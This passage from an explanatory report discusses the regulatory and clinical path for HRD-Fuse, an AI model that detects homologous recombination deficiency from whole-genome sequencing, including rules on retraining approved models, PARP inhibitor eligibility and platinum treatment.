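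Developers may want to retrain an AI model after regulators have approved it, a problem that older tests do not raise. FDA guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer describe planned changes in advance and make them later without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Singapore updated its software guidelines in December 2025 and now has a streamlined route for such changes, according to Baker McKenzie. The Health Sciences Authority (2026) describes these guidelines as covering the whole life cycle of machine-learning devices. Baker McKenzie also reports that separate guidance from March 2026 sets out the responsibilities of developers, hospitals and doctors.

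The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical product that needs assessment by a notified body. The training data for such AI must represent the intended patients well enough, so the developers of a model like HRD-Fuse would have to document whose tumors they used.

#### Has any WGS-based HRD test been approved?

No HRD test based on whole-genome sequencing (WGS) had FDA approval in February 2025, when Witz and colleagues published their review. The two approved HRD tests both use gene panels. SOPHiA Genetics and SeqOne sell tests that include shallow WGS, but the FDA had not approved them, and they measure only large-scale damage. HRDetect and CHORD were still research tools years after publication. Good accuracy in published studies has not been enough to bring WGS-based HRD tests into routine use.

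### Which drugs could a patient receive?

Even an approved test helps only if a positive result leads to treatment. The next table lists the US rules for which patients qualified for PARP inhibitors, as Witz and colleagues described them in early 2025.

| Cancer | Main basis for treatment |
|---|---|
| Ovarian | BRCA mutation or, for some uses, a positive HRD test |
| Breast | Inherited BRCA mutation |
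| Pancreatic | Inherited BRCA mutation |
| Prostate | Mutation in BRCA or, for olaparib, certain other repair genes |

Genomic scars alone could qualify a patient for a PARP inhibitor only in ovarian cancer. Tempus's test found HRD in more mesotheliomas and sarcomas than CHORD did, but Witz and colleagues note that HRD was not an approved reason to give a PARP inhibitor in either cancer. A positive result is therefore least likely to give patients access to these drugs in the cancers where HRD-Fuse's reported advantage is greatest.

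Such patients would usually need a clinical trial or special permission. *The Knowledge Connector decision support system for multiomics-based precision oncology* (Hübschmann, Kreutzfeldt et al., 2026) describes a 43-year-old woman with undifferentiated thyroid cancer, in which HRD is unexpected. Sequencing found HRD, and her doctors had her screened for a trial of a drug combination that included olaparib. Many patients never start a treatment matched to their test result. In the Dutch study, 373 patients had a finding that matched an experimental treatment, and 71 of them (19%) started one.

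Platinum is easier to obtain. It is an old, fairly cheap class of drug that doctors already use for many cancers, including lung, bladder and ovarian cancer, without testing for HRD. Where platinum is an accepted option but not the usual choice, a positive HRD-Fuse result could influence treatment without a new drug approval. Where platinum is already standard, the result would matter mainly if doctors withheld the drug from patients who tested negative. That would require strong evidence that these patients gain little from platinum, because a false negative could deprive them of an effective treatment.
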